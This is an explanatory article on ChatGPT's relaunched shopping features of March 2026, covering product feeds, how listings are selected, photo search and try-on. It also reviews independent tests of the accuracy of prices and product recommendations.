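# ChatGPT's relaunched shopping experience of March 2026

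## What OpenAI released in March 2026 and what came before

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Its developer, the American company OpenAI, has been adding shopping functions to it since April 2025. Someone who asks for a desk lamp under $60, for example, gets products with pictures and prices alongside a written answer. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI relaunched these functions and announced the changes in a post called *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). The relaunched version has a more visual layout, compares products side by side, and lets users start from a photo. The shops handle payment.

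### The basic terms

The merchant is the business that sells the lamp, takes the payment, and handles delivery and returns. It can be a national chain or one person with an online store. OpenAI has not filled this role. Even when some users could pay inside ChatGPT, the money went directly to the merchant.

ChatGPT shows each item as a product listing with an image, a price and other details. Some of those details come from a product feed, a structured file or data stream that a merchant uses to send its catalog to OpenAI. The feed labels the price, so software does not have to find it in the text of a web page. Shopify, whose software runs online stores for millions of merchants, sends OpenAI their combined product data, called Shopify Catalog.

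Merchants share their feeds through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. It defines how merchants and AI assistants exchange product, order and payment data.

The handoff is the point where the shopper moves from ChatGPT's results to the merchant's own site or app to buy. A few merchants also run a retailer app, a service inside ChatGPT that they build and control.

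The conversion rate is the share of shoppers who buy, and it depends heavily on who counts as a shopper. Suppose 10,000 people see a listing for the lamp, 500 click through to the merchant, and 15 buy it. The conversion rate is 3% if only those who clicked count as shoppers, and 0.15% if everyone who saw the listing does. Comparing one study's 3% with another's 0.15% would be worthless if the studies counted shoppers in these different ways.

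### The announcement of 24 March

OpenAI aimed the update at people who have not decided what to buy. They can describe a need and a budget, or upload a picture and ask for something similar, and then narrow the results with further messages. ChatGPT shows products side by side with their prices, reviews and features. OpenAI illustrated this with three phone screens, which showed lounge chairs matching a given style, a comparison table of specifications and prices, and a grid of wrap dresses with filters. The company also claimed better speed, relevance and product coverage but gave no measurements.

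OpenAI extended ACP, which it had introduced six months earlier for payments inside ChatGPT, so that merchants could also use it to send product feeds and promotions for display in search results. OpenAI said in the post that Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected. Merchants on Shopify did not need to do anything because Shopify Catalog already covered them. OpenAI also moved away from Instant Checkout, which let US users pay for some products inside ChatGPT, and sent buyers to merchants' own checkouts instead. Walmart launched a retailer app the same day.

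Four plans for individuals received the update during that week: Free; Go, a low-cost subscription; Plus, at $20 a month; and Pro, which then cost $200 a month. It is unclear whether the plans for organizations (Business, Enterprise and, for education, Edu) also received it. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* on the same day that the improvements were going to "all ChatGPT users", which, taken literally, includes people on those plans. But OpenAI's separate *ChatGPT Business* release notes have no entry on shopping for March 2026.

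The missing entry in the Business log is poor evidence that Business customers didn't get the shopping update. That log also omits a 25 March change to how ChatGPT handles long pasted text, although the general log lists Business users among those who got it. Enterprise and Edu administrators can switch web search on or off for a whole workspace, according to OpenAI's guidance for them, and switching it off would presumably remove product results too. It is unclear whether these plans had the new shopping features in March.

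OpenAI named no countries either. The update most likely went out worldwide, because the company usually lists its exceptions. A day earlier, when it announced a library for users' files, it had told people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom that they would have to wait, but it attached no such condition to shopping. The seven chains do much or all of their business in North America, with Sephora the main exception, so a shopper in Lisbon may have had the new design but few of those stores' products.

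OpenAI did not specify which devices the update worked on, though it showed the update on phone screens. It specified devices only for Walmart's app, which opened in web browsers first, with iPhone and Android versions to follow. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists availability as "mobile and web", but it also covers functions added months after the relaunch, so it is not conclusive evidence of what worked in March. The earlier shopping features had run on both phones and the web, and there is no sign that this one was different.

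### The steps from April 2025 to early March 2026

OpenAI began rolling out shopping results in ChatGPT on 28 April 2025 to Free, Plus and Pro users and to people without an account, in every region where ChatGPT operated, according to PPC Land (2025). A question such as "best 4K monitor under $500" brought up a scrollable row of cards with images, star ratings, prices and summaries of user reviews, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gains New Shopping Features With Visual Search and More* (2025). Tapping a card opened more details and a link to the retailer, and an "Ask about this" button let the user ask more about that product. OpenAI warned that some personalization might not work in places with stricter privacy rules, such as the UK and the EU. The first categories were fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics, TechSpot reported, and buyers paid on the merchant's website.

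OpenAI did not accept product feeds from merchants at the time and instead took merchant data from outside providers. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT listed merchants largely in the order the providers ranked them, without adjusting for price, shipping or return policy.

Two minor updates followed. In June 2025 OpenAI began letting users search the web with an uploaded image, and in mid-September it said that ChatGPT had become better at telling whether someone wanted to see products.

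OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, together with ACP. American users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans could buy from US Etsy sellers without leaving the chat, and OpenAI promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would join soon. Spanx, Skims and Glossier were the first of these to join, on 20 November.

Four days later, OpenAI released shopping research, a slower and more thorough tool than the April cards (*Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, 2025). The user described a need, and ChatGPT asked about budget, features or who the item was for. As it searched the web, it suggested products that the user could mark "More like this" or "Not interested". After a few minutes it delivered a buyer's guide with the top products, their differences and links to retailers. The tool ran on a small version of GPT-5, one of OpenAI's language models, trained specifically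 for shopping tasks. OpenAI offered it on phones and the web to signed-in users of the same four plans that it would name in March 2026, and said that purchases through Instant Checkout would come later.

In early March 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling back payment inside ChatGPT, and an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that purchases would go through apps instead, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, by the research firm Forrester, dates the removal of Instant Checkout to 4 March. Product listings remained, and Shopify told Forrester on 6 March that it was still supplying its merchants' products to ChatGPT, according to *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.

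Accounts differ on how completely OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout. Forrester wrote that OpenAI had removed it, whereas MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) described OpenAI as "deprioritizing" it as a standalone product. The business technology publication TechInformed found that OpenAI's merchant documentation still listed the feature as available to approved partners after the relaunch. OpenAI probably kept the technical route open for a few merchants but stopped building its shopping service around it. The trade press treated the feature as finished. Within three days of the relaunch, Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) looked back on its lackluster results.

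### Old functions and new ones

The research firm EMARKETER observed in *OpenAI revamps its shopping experience* that OpenAI had offered few specifics on how the new functions differed from those ChatGPT already had. The comparison therefore has to come from the three launches themselves.

| Function | April 2025 | November 2025 (shopping research) | March 2026 | What changed in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
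| Images, prices and reviews | Scrollable cards | Part of a buyer's guide | More visual results in the chat | Improved |
| Starting from a photo | Not announced; image search came in June 2025 | Yes, to find lookalikes | Yes, in the chat | Repackaged |
| Side-by-side comparison | Cards only | Yes, with trade-offs | Yes, with price, reviews and features | Repackaged, with a promise of more speed |
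| Refining results | Follow-up questions on a product | Clarifying questions and product feedback | Further messages in the chat | Repackaged |
| Source of product data | Outside providers, no direct feeds | Public retail websites | Also feeds and promotions through ACP | ACP's use for product discovery was new |
| Place of payment | Merchant's site | Merchant's site, Instant Checkout planned | Merchant's site or a retailer app | Walmart's app was new |

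EMARKETER's complaint is largely justified for the features shoppers see. Photo search and side-by-side comparison were the two most visible items in the March announcement, but people on the same plans could already do both four months earlier. OpenAI's examples in November included a user who had a picture of a dress and wanted a similar one, full length and under $250, and another who asked ChatGPT to compare three strollers and explain the trade-offs.

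The March release did change where shoppers found these functions and how long they took. In November OpenAI had said that an ordinary reply could handle quick questions, such as checking a price, but had recommended shopping research, which took a few minutes, for comparisons or lists of requirements. In March it put comparison into the ordinary chat and promised results "in seconds". This is more convenient, but the results may be less accurate, since a tool that spends minutes reading product pages has more chances to catch a wrong price than one that answers at once. OpenAI published nothing in March to show whether the faster results were as accurate. In November it had described a test that measured the share of recommended products that met the user's stated requirements.

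The change in product data is a stronger reason to call the relaunch new. In April 2025, merchants had no feed through which to correct an old price in a listing. By March 2026, large chains were sending their catalogs to OpenAI, and ACP, which began as a way to take payments, had become mainly a way to supply product data for listings. Shoppers would notice this only through fresher prices and fewer missing products. TechInformed similarly interpreted the update as a move toward a narrower role in which ChatGPT helps people find and compare products while merchants keep control of the sale.

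Some of ChatGPT's shopping functions came later. On 24 June 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, to keep better track of several requirements at once and to make more use of a shopper's location. On 1 October it added a "Try on" button, which generates a picture of the user wearing a garment or accessory, and a way to save products in folders. Shopping research, meanwhile, has become hard to find in OpenAI's help pages. The web address of its former help page now opens OpenAI's general shopping article, *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, where the name does not appear. OpenAI may have merged the tool into ordinary shopping results, but the article does not cover what happened to it.

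## Finding products by description or photo

A shopper starts by typing a request into ChatGPT's usual message box. Product listings appear if ChatGPT treats the message as a sign that the person wants to buy something. OpenAI's example is a request for help finding dog costumes, and the company advises shoppers to include a budget, preferences and any requirements. Asking for "a desk lamp under $60 that clamps onto the desk and takes a standard bulb" instead of just "a desk lamp" gives ChatGPT three conditions to match, which the shopper can then check.

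### From the question to a search

OpenAI has only partly disclosed how ChatGPT then handles the request. According to *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the chatbot typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers, and it may send narrower queries after the first results.

ChatGPT can add information to these queries that the user did not type. It can add a general location, estimated from the user's internet address, and, if the user has turned on memory, details remembered from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Presumably, it could also add a remembered preference for leather-free shoes to a product search.

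Outside analysts have tried to work out the rest. *Deconstructing ChatGPT Shopping Research Part 1* (2025) traced how ChatGPT handled a request for toys for five-year-olds who love soccer. ChatGPT checked for relevant memories, decided whether to search the web, chose a simple search over a complex one, and wrote its queries. The order may have changed since that test in November 2025.

Analysts call the rewriting step "query fan-out", and for shopping it seems to produce two kinds of query. Tom Wells, a researcher at the search analytics company Peec AI, compared 1.1 million product queries with the web queries that ChatGPT wrote for the same prompts. He reported in Search Engine Land's *New finding* that more than 98% of the product queries were different from the web queries. The product queries were also shorter, at about seven words compared with 12. Wells says this is because a web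 query needs enough context to find relevant articles, while a product query only has to bring up a page of products.

Profound, which tracks how brands appear in chatbots' answers, saw the same division in network logs from June 2026. It inferred that the web queries supply the written part of the answer and the product queries supply the listings, but it could not trace any individual query to the source it returned.

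Judging by Wells's figures, ChatGPT runs only one product search for most prompts. He counted an average of 1.16 product queries and 2.4 web queries per prompt. If every prompt had at least one product query, at most 16% had two or more. Most of the extra searches are therefore web queries, which are used for the text around the listings.

The number of queries also changes over time. Promptwatch's *How to Use ChatGPT Query Fanouts in 2026* (2026) reported that web queries had dropped off and then returned on 8 April, often with only one per response. In its example, ChatGPT turned a question about the best noise-canceling headphones into a search for the same words with "2026" at the end.

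Wells also checked where the products came from by comparing about 43,000 ChatGPT listings with the first 40 unpaid Google Shopping results for the same queries. He found a close match for 83% of the listings. The figure for Bing was 11%. This is good evidence that ChatGPT was drawing on Google's results at the time, but it is a poor guide to the end of 2026, because Profound found a sharp shift toward merchants' own product feeds in July.

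### How ChatGPT selects products

A search can return far more products than ChatGPT shows. OpenAI lists the factors used to choose which ones to show, but not their weights. The table shows the list as of December 2026. The clown example is OpenAI's, and the other effects are illustrations.

| Input | What it is | Possible effect on a search for a dog costume |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The user's words, including any budget | "Goofy" brings up joke designs |
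| Memory | Details kept from earlier chats | A stated dislike of clowns rules out clown costumes |
| Custom instructions | Standing directions that the user has written | "I only buy washable fabrics" favors some materials |
| Product metadata | Structured details such as price and description, from merchants and other providers | A costume with no stated size is harder to match to a large dog |
| The model's own prior answer | What the model produces before it considers new search results | Familiar kinds of costume get a head start |
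| Safety standards and product policies | OpenAI's rules on what ChatGPT may show | A prohibited item stays out |

The answer the model generates before searching is the least obvious of these. A language model can name well-known products without searching because it has learned about them from its training text. If those names influence the choice, an established product probably has an advantage over one that came out last month. OpenAI has not said how large the effect is.

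The weight of each factor depends on the request. If a shopper asks for goofy dog costumes without giving a budget, ChatGPT may consider price, reviews and ease of use together. OpenAI says ChatGPT will focus more on price if the shopper gives a budget of $30. This guarantees less than a retailer's price filter, which removes everything above the limit. ChatGPT could still show a $34 costume with excellent reviews, so the shopper has to check the prices.

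In Profound's data on about 201,000 shopping prompts from June 2026, products in first position had a median of 787 reviews, compared with 352 for those in fourth position or lower. Promotional prices were rare everywhere but slightly more common at the top (1.19% against 1.05%). The gap in reviews doesn't prove that ChatGPT uses review counts to rank products, because popular products collect more reviews and also get more mentions on the websites that ChatGPT reads.

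### Reading the results

The listings appear in a scrollable row or one at a time, often with a short explanation of the recommendation nearby. Selecting a listing opens a panel that includes related products and the merchants that sell the item.

The number of listings varies. Profound counted about four per prompt, while Wells, whose team wrote prompts to bring up product carousels, worked with rows of eight. Both are small selections, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may not show every available product, so a suitable product may exist even if it doesn't appear in the results.

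The short text is the best place to start because it can show how ChatGPT understood the request. If someone asked for a quiet fan and the text describes a powerful one, the search has gone wrong regardless of price or ratings. Prices, labels and ratings need separate checks.

### Starting from a photo

A shopper who likes a chair in a café but finds its shape hard to describe can photograph it and ask for something similar. To add the picture, the user taps the + icon by the message box and selects "Add photos & files". OpenAI says users can also drag or paste the image into the box. Each image can be up to 20 MB.

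OpenAI illustrated the March update with a photo of a shirt and a request for similar products. Before the update, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is turning into a shopping platform with product images*, ChatGPT responded with general style tips and the names of some brands. Afterward, it showed specific products with pictures and prices, and a table comparing fabric, fit and price range. Because OpenAI chose the example, it shows what the company intended but is weak evidence of how often the matches are good. The earlier response also represents only ordinary chat, since the slower shopping research tool could already look for similar items.

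OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT matches a photo to products. ChatGPT could turn the photo into a description, such as "walnut lounge chair curved arms beige cushion", and search for those words. Or it could compare the photo directly with merchants' product pictures, using software that measures visual similarity. It could also combine the two methods, for example by finding candidates with words and then ranking them by appearance.

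The difference matters to shoppers because a seven-word query can include a color and a type of wood but can convey little about the exact curve of an armrest. Comparing images directly would preserve the curve but might miss that the "walnut" is printed plastic. Wells and Profound studied queries and listings in general and did not test photos separately, so their work can't show which method ChatGPT uses.

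OpenAI has also not said whether it searches a collection of pictures, and if so which one, or how it picks out one object in a photo of a crowded room. It has not published an accuracy figure for photo searches. Google has explained a little more about its equivalent. *Ask a Techspert* describes a shopper who asks AI Mode, Google's conversational search service, for more options like the second skirt in a set of results. The system uses the image of that skirt to start a new round of searches.

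A photo works best with a sentence that names the object and the features that matter. For example, the request "Find chairs like the one on the left, with the same curved arms; the color is not important" specifies which chair to match and which differences are acceptable.

### Narrowing the results in further messages

After seeing the first results, the shopper can add a condition, drop one or ask for alternatives. ChatGPT should then produce a new selection that takes the earlier messages into account. The following three-message search is an invented example.

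A shopper uploads a photo of a brown leather armchair with wooden legs and asks for chairs that look like it. The request should produce armchairs of a similar shape and color, with no limit on price. The shopper should check the material, because a photo cannot establish that the original is leather and many chairs that look the same have a synthetic cover. If real leather matters, the shopper should say so and then look for it in the merchant's description.

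Next the shopper sets a limit of $300. Cheaper chairs in roughly the same style should replace those above that price. The shopper also needs to check the full cost, because furniture delivery is expensive. A $279 chair with a $60 delivery charge comes to $339. "Under $300 including delivery" is a clearer request, though only the merchant can confirm the total.

In the third message, the shopper says the chair has to fit a 29-inch gap, so it can be no more than 28 inches wide. This should remove the wider chairs and leave the other two conditions in place. The shopper needs to check the overall width, including the arms, because product pages often list the seat width as well, and a chair with a 24-inch seat may be 31 inches wide overall.

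Adding a condition in the third message also risks making ChatGPT overlook an earlier one. It might find a chair of the right width that costs $340, or one that fits the gap and the budget but has metal legs. OpenAI intended its June 2026 update to help ChatGPT track several requirements at once, which suggests that this had been a weakness. A shopper can reduce the risk by repeating the full list: a brown leather armchair with wooden legs, under $300 with delivery, at most 28 inches wide.

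When no product meets every condition, ChatGPT may show the nearest matches without making clear which condition each one misses. The gaps are easier to see if the user asks it to state each chair's price, material and overall width, and to mark any detail it could not find.

### When a search goes wrong

ChatGPT can misread what a shopper wants. OpenAI acknowledges this with the example of dog costumes. ChatGPT might leave out clown costumes because the shopper once said they disliked clowns, even though they might have been happy to see a dog dressed as one. The shopper can correct this in the next message. They can also point out that ChatGPT showed products too early when they wanted buying advice, or ask for specific items with prices if they wanted products and got only text.

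The clown example also involves an old preference, and such errors are harder to spot because the shopper sees only the results that remain. Someone who spent last winter looking for baby furniture may not realize that a search for a chest of drawers now favors nursery furniture. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI made these influences easier to find by starting to add a view of memory sources to its consumer plans, first on the web and later on phones. Selecting "Sources" below a reply can show the past chat, saved memory or custom instruction that contributed to it, though the list may be incomplete.

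According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory saved from it. To remove an old preference, the user has to delete both, along with any file or other source that contains the same information. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to a detail less often but leaves the original in place. For a single search, it is quicker to state the new preference or open a temporary chat. Temporary chats ignore memory and custom instructions by default, but since 27 August users have been able to choose a personalized version when they start one.

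When a photo search fails, by contrast, the product tends to look right but be made of the wrong material. Veneer can pass for solid oak in a small picture, and polyester for silk. Asking for "more like this" won't help, because the product already looks right. It's better to name the material and what to exclude, as in "solid oak, no veneer", and then read the specification on the merchant's page.

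A product can also meet every stated condition and still be a bad choice. Which?, a British consumer organization, asked ChatGPT for five child car seats under £300, and one of the recommended seats, the Joie Every Stage FX, was the subject of a Which? safety alert. The seat had passed the legally required tests but did poorly in Which?'s own frontal crash test, which uses higher speeds and forces. Which? had not asked for more than the legal minimum, and OpenAI's product policies did not exclude the seat. For products where safety matters, shoppers are better off asking for independent test results and reading them at the source.

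### Trying on and saving products

On 1 October 2026, ChatGPT added virtual try-on and saved products, both of which work on phones and the web. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Introduces Virtual Try-On Feature To See How Clothes Look On You* (2026) reported a worldwide rollout.

To try on an item, the user selects the button on its listing and takes or uploads a selfie. Oberoi (2026) tested the feature in Canada for *ChatGPT just borrowed one of Google Shopping's best tricks*, and ChatGPT also asked him for a full-body photo. When he gave it a link to an overcoat it had not recommended, it showed him wearing the coat. He also uploaded a photo of an outfit he liked and got similar products to buy and a try-on picture. He considered this combination of photo search and preview the feature's main strength.

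The preview is a generated image that can suggest whether a color or cut suits someone. OpenAI warns that it may misrepresent both the product and the person and that it does not guarantee fit or size. Shoppers still need the merchant's size chart and return policy.

ChatGPT keeps the user's selfie or body photo as a reference photo for later try-ons. The user can replace or delete it in Settings > Personalization > Reference photos. OpenAI's shopping instructions give no expiry date for unused reference photos, so a photo may remain until the user deletes it.

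Deleting the reference photo probably does not remove the try-on pictures already made from it. ChatGPT automatically saves the images it generates, and according to OpenAI's *Images in ChatGPT*, users delete an image by deleting the conversation that produced it. Parents who have linked a teenager's account to their own may be able to block image creation and editing on the teenager's account, which would presumably stop try-ons too.

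An ordinary photo uploaded for a search, such as the picture of the armchair, follows different rules. ChatGPT saves uploaded files to the user's Library, where they stay until the user deletes them. OpenAI extended the Library to Free and Go users on 14 May 2026. Photos uploaded in a temporary chat are not saved there, so a temporary chat is the better choice for a picture that shows someone's home. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats to improve its models unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls.

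To save a product, the user selects the bookmark icon on its listing, which adds it to Favorites. Users can also create folders, for example one for each room of a new apartment. Saved items appear in the Library, and selecting the filled bookmark removes an item from Favorites. OpenAI has not promised to hold a price or reserve stock for saved products, so a shopper who returns a month later needs to check both again.

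## Checking prices, ratings and comparisons

A product listing mixes information from merchants with text that ChatGPT writes. The price comes from a merchant or a data provider, but ChatGPT writes the label "Budget-friendly" on the product picture. Both appear in the same design, so shoppers can easily mistake a generated label for a checked fact. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of December 2026, except for the origin of the star rating, which OpenAI explained in 2025.

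| Item | Where it comes from | What it means | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and description | ChatGPT simplifies text from data providers | A readable name for the product | That every detail in the merchant's title is still there |
| First price | Usually the first merchant in ChatGPT's list | What that merchant charges for the item | The lowest price, or the total with shipping and tax |
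| "Best price" | The prices ChatGPT has for several merchants | The lowest price it knows of | That no other shop is cheaper |
| "Budget-friendly", "Most popular" | ChatGPT, from reviews and other data | A general impression of the product | A low price or high sales |
| Star rating | Reviews elsewhere, sometimes from several sites | How reviewers scored the product | That the reviews are genuine |
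| Review summary | ChatGPT, from reviews on public websites | Common likes and dislikes | That it mentions every serious fault |

### What the price covers

When several merchants sell the same item, ChatGPT tries to highlight the cheapest offer in the listing's panel and may mark it "Best price". The label covers only the merchants ChatGPT has data for, so another shop could be cheaper. OpenAI has not said whether the label takes shipping into account.

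The merchant with the lower listed price can be more expensive after shipping. Suppose a shopper wants a clamp-on desk lamp for under $60 in total, and ChatGPT finds the same model at two merchants.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $48.00 | $54.00 |
| Shipping | $12.95 | Free |
| Sales tax (8% of the listed price) | $3.84 | $4.32 |
| Total | $64.79 | $58.32 |

If ChatGPT puts Shop B first, the listing shows $54. The shopper opens it, sees Shop A at $48, perhaps with the "Best price" label, and expects to save $6. At checkout, however, Shop A costs $6.47 more and exceeds the budget.

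Either shop's terms may also be out of date. OpenAI warns that new prices and shipping terms can take some time to reach ChatGPT, so it might still show free shipping from Shop B if the shop ended the offer that morning. In 2025 OpenAI also warned that estimated taxes and delivery fees might differ from the final charges, according to PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* (2025).

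### Titles, labels and reviews

Merchants often give the same product different names, so ChatGPT writes a simpler title, which can lose detail. A merchant might call the lamp "Clamp desk lamp, black, standard socket, bulb not included", and ChatGPT might shorten this to "Black clamp desk lamp". The shopper would then have to open the merchant's page to learn that the bulb isn't included.

Language models can also assume too much from a product's title. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them (39%), the main error was assuming that a product had features such as "ultrasonic" or "pet-safe" without confirming them on its page. The model had usually guessed from the title. In another eight, it made up specifications or prices, or attached them to the wrong product. These figures cover only failed tasks, and a language model classified the errors.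 GPT-5 also worked in a test environment, where it looked up products with software tools and had to return product numbers, whereas ChatGPT users see the listings and can question them. The study therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT makes these mistakes.

The feature labels are less precise than they seem. OpenAI explains that "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, which is different from a low price. A $180 office chair could get the label because reviewers compare it with $600 chairs. OpenAI has not defined "Most popular", which could refer to sales, the number of reviews or mentions in articles.

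OpenAI said in 2025 that star ratings may combine scores from several sources, so they may not match the rating on any one website. It has not published the formula, and different formulas can give noticeably different ratings. If one shop has 2,000 reviews of a lamp averaging 4.6 stars and another has 100 averaging 3.9, counting every review equally gives about 4.6, while averaging the two shops' scores gives 4.25. OpenAI does not verify ratings or reviews, so fake ones could raise either figure.

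The review summaries highlight what reviewers commonly like and dislike, so they may omit a rare but serious fault. If 300 people praise a lamp's light and four report that the clamp cracked, the summary could reasonably leave out the cracking. Sorting the merchant's own reviews by lowest score takes a minute and is a better way to find such problems.

### Reading a comparison table

Evertune, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, examined 21,000 ChatGPT responses to shopping prompts from 26 March, two days after the announcement. *The New Face of ChatGPT Shopping* reports that almost 6,400 of them, or about 30%, contained a table comparing products. The tables appeared in all 11 product categories tested.

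Of the responses with tables, 88% included a row called "Best for" or "Best use", which might mention a night out for a purse or outdoor use for a power strip. The row is ChatGPT's recommendation, although it appears alongside prices and measurements. A poor recommendation matters little for a purse, but a shopper needs to check the manufacturer's outdoor rating for a power strip before using it outdoors.

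A table can also mix up versions of a product. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tried ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on sport utility vehicles. All three produced impressive-looking charts but frequently confused the 2024, 2025 and 2026 model years, even though one of the vehicles had recently been redesigned. ChatGPT recommended a 2026 Cadillac XT6, a model discontinued in the United States in 2025, and a nonexistent hybrid, the Lexus TX350h. It also sometimes showed pictures of the wrong vehicle. The test involved 2026 models but may have taken place before the relaunch, and these examples do not establish an error rate.

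The same confusion could affect phones, laptops or vacuum cleaners, which manufacturers often update without changing the name much. Such errors are easier to catch if the shopper asks ChatGPT to add the exact model number and year to the table, then compares the number with the one on the merchant's page.

### OpenAI's accuracy test of November 2025

OpenAI published accuracy scores when it launched shopping research, the slower tool that preceded the relaunch. The test used difficult requests with many requirements, such as price, color, material and specifications. For each response, OpenAI calculated the percentage of recommended products that met those requirements.

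Shopping research scored 64%, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). GPT-5-Thinking, a general model that works through a problem before answering, scored 56%, and ChatGPT Search, the ordinary web search function, scored 37%.

Search Engine Journal instead gave 52% for shopping research, which is probably a mistake. That score would have put the tool behind GPT-5-Thinking, but The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches “Personal Shopping Assistant” Research Tool Inside ChatGPT* reported that it outperformed all three models in the comparison: GPT-5-Thinking, ChatGPT Search and GPT-5-Thinking-mini, the model OpenAI built it on. The 52% may have been GPT-5-Thinking-mini's score.

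In a list of five products, about three would meet every condition at 64%, and about two at 37%. Simpler requests should produce better results, since OpenAI deliberately chose hard ones. But the measure does not cover quality, so a lamp that matches the requested price, color and size counts as correct even if its clamp breaks within a week.

These scores are for an earlier feature, but they suggest that ordinary chat had to improve a great deal in four months for the March version to be as accurate as shopping research. OpenAI moved comparisons from that slower tool into ordinary chat, and ordinary search had scored 27 percentage points lower. OpenAI acknowledged in November that even shopping research could get prices and availability wrong.

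### Independent tests of prices and product facts

The largest price check of 2026 came from Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims and so has a commercial interest in finding errors. In September it published a study of the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the company asked each version 220 questions, five times each, and collected 8,794 responses. The products included laptops, televisions, mattresses and sunscreen.

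Of 913 prices that Product.ai could check, 85% matched the current listed price. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300. In *Study*, Cawley (2026) quoted the company's researchers as finding "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". On most products, a missed weekend sale seems too small to explain errors that large. The assistants may have given the price of a different version, such as a laptop with less storage or a smaller mattress. If so, checking the model number would catch many of the errors.

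The 85% covers all four services, and ChatGPT's figure may be higher or lower. If ChatGPT's figure were also 85% and the errors were independent, a table of five products would have a 56% chance of at least one wrong price. It is unclear whether the prices came from ChatGPT's product listings or from its written answers, which may use different sources.

Product.ai reported a rate of "costly errors" for each service. The rate for ChatGPT's paid version was 17%, compared with 14% for Perplexity's, which was the lowest, 21% for Claude's and 54% for Gemini's. Because "costly error" isn't clearly defined, the figures are more useful for ranking the services than for predicting what a shopper might lose.

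The study became better known for Cawley's headline that AI shopping assistants were "wrong 86% of the time". The 86% was the share of questions that produced a repeatable factual conflict, such as a contradictory price, an old product presented as current, or a specification that differed between services. A question could count as a conflict even if most of the answers were right, for example if seven versions gave a laptop's correct weight and the eighth repeatedly gave a different one. The 86% is therefore not an error rate for ChatGPT or any other service.

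Questions that compared two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions. This is probably partly because comparisons involve more facts. If each fact had a 10% chance of causing a conflict, a question with five facts would have a 41% chance of at least one, and a question with ten would have a 65% chance. Comparisons give the shopper more facts to check, even if ChatGPT is just as accurate about each one.

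Smarter Sorting's *How We Tested 5 AI Shopping Assistants Across 2,500 Interactions* describes an earlier test with a stricter standard. Before the relaunch, the product-data company tried five assistants, including ChatGPT running on GPT-5.2, on 100 products. It counted any deviation in a product's identity, ingredients, hazards or regulatory status as an error but allowed some variation in price and shipping. Across all five assistants, 71.8% of the steps were not fully accurate. A missing ingredient matters to someone with an allergy, but many shoppers would have found some of those answers good enough. Like the Product.ai price check, the result combines several services and comes from a company that works in this field.

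### Whether the recommended product is any good

Consumer organizations can check quality as well as facts because they test products themselves. *Can you trust AI to recommend products?*, published by the Australian organization Choice before the relaunch, compared ChatGPT's suggestions with Choice's own laboratory results. ChatGPT praised the Ninja AF160 air fryer, which had scored 60% on frozen chips, the third-worst result among 37 models. It also recommended a robot vacuum that cheaper models had beaten on both of Choice's performance measures.

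Which?, the British organization that found a poorly performing child car seat among ChatGPT's suggestions, also reported that the "best" products included a phone that was out of support (Morgan, *AI told us to buy these 8 products*). Such a phone can have good reviews and a low price, but its manufacturer no longer provides security updates. Most of its reviews probably date from when it was new, so a summary of them would not reveal the problem.

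The examples of bad advice that both organizations published show why star ratings can't replace testing, since few buyers cook the same 700 grams of chips in 37 air fryers and hardly any can crash-test a car seat. The examples don't show how often ChatGPT gives bad advice.

ChatGPT can also sound more certain than its answers justify. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) tested the public ChatGPT website from the Netherlands in early September 2026. The researchers asked it 117 product questions that real people had written to chatbots. They asked each question three times, without signing in and with a fresh browser each time. When asked, ChatGPT identified its model as GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers could not confirm this.

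Of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, 79% included a first-person preference such as "my pick", and 73% called a product the best. Only 7% of Gemini's answers included such a preference, as did 2% of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results.

Yet ChatGPT's recommendations changed more between attempts than those of the other two. The researchers measured the overlap between two answers by dividing the number of products they shared by the total number of distinct products, so 1 means identical recommendations and 0 means none in common. ChatGPT averaged 0.178, compared with 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for AI Overviews. For two lists of five products, 0.178 corresponds to one or two in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

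The list can change without being wrong, since a shop may sell 20 decent desk lamps, and the researchers did not score accuracy. But "my pick" might be a different product an hour later, which a shopper can easily check by asking again in a new chat. A product that comes up twice may only be better known, so the shopper still needs a reason to prefer it.

The sources below an answer sometimes provide that reason. ChatGPT showed at least one source in 79% of its responses, with a median of three websites when it showed any. Of the websites shown, 57% were editorial or product-review sites, led by TechRadar and Tom's Guide, although this classification was exploratory. Readers can open a review to check whether the reviewer tested the product and which version they used.

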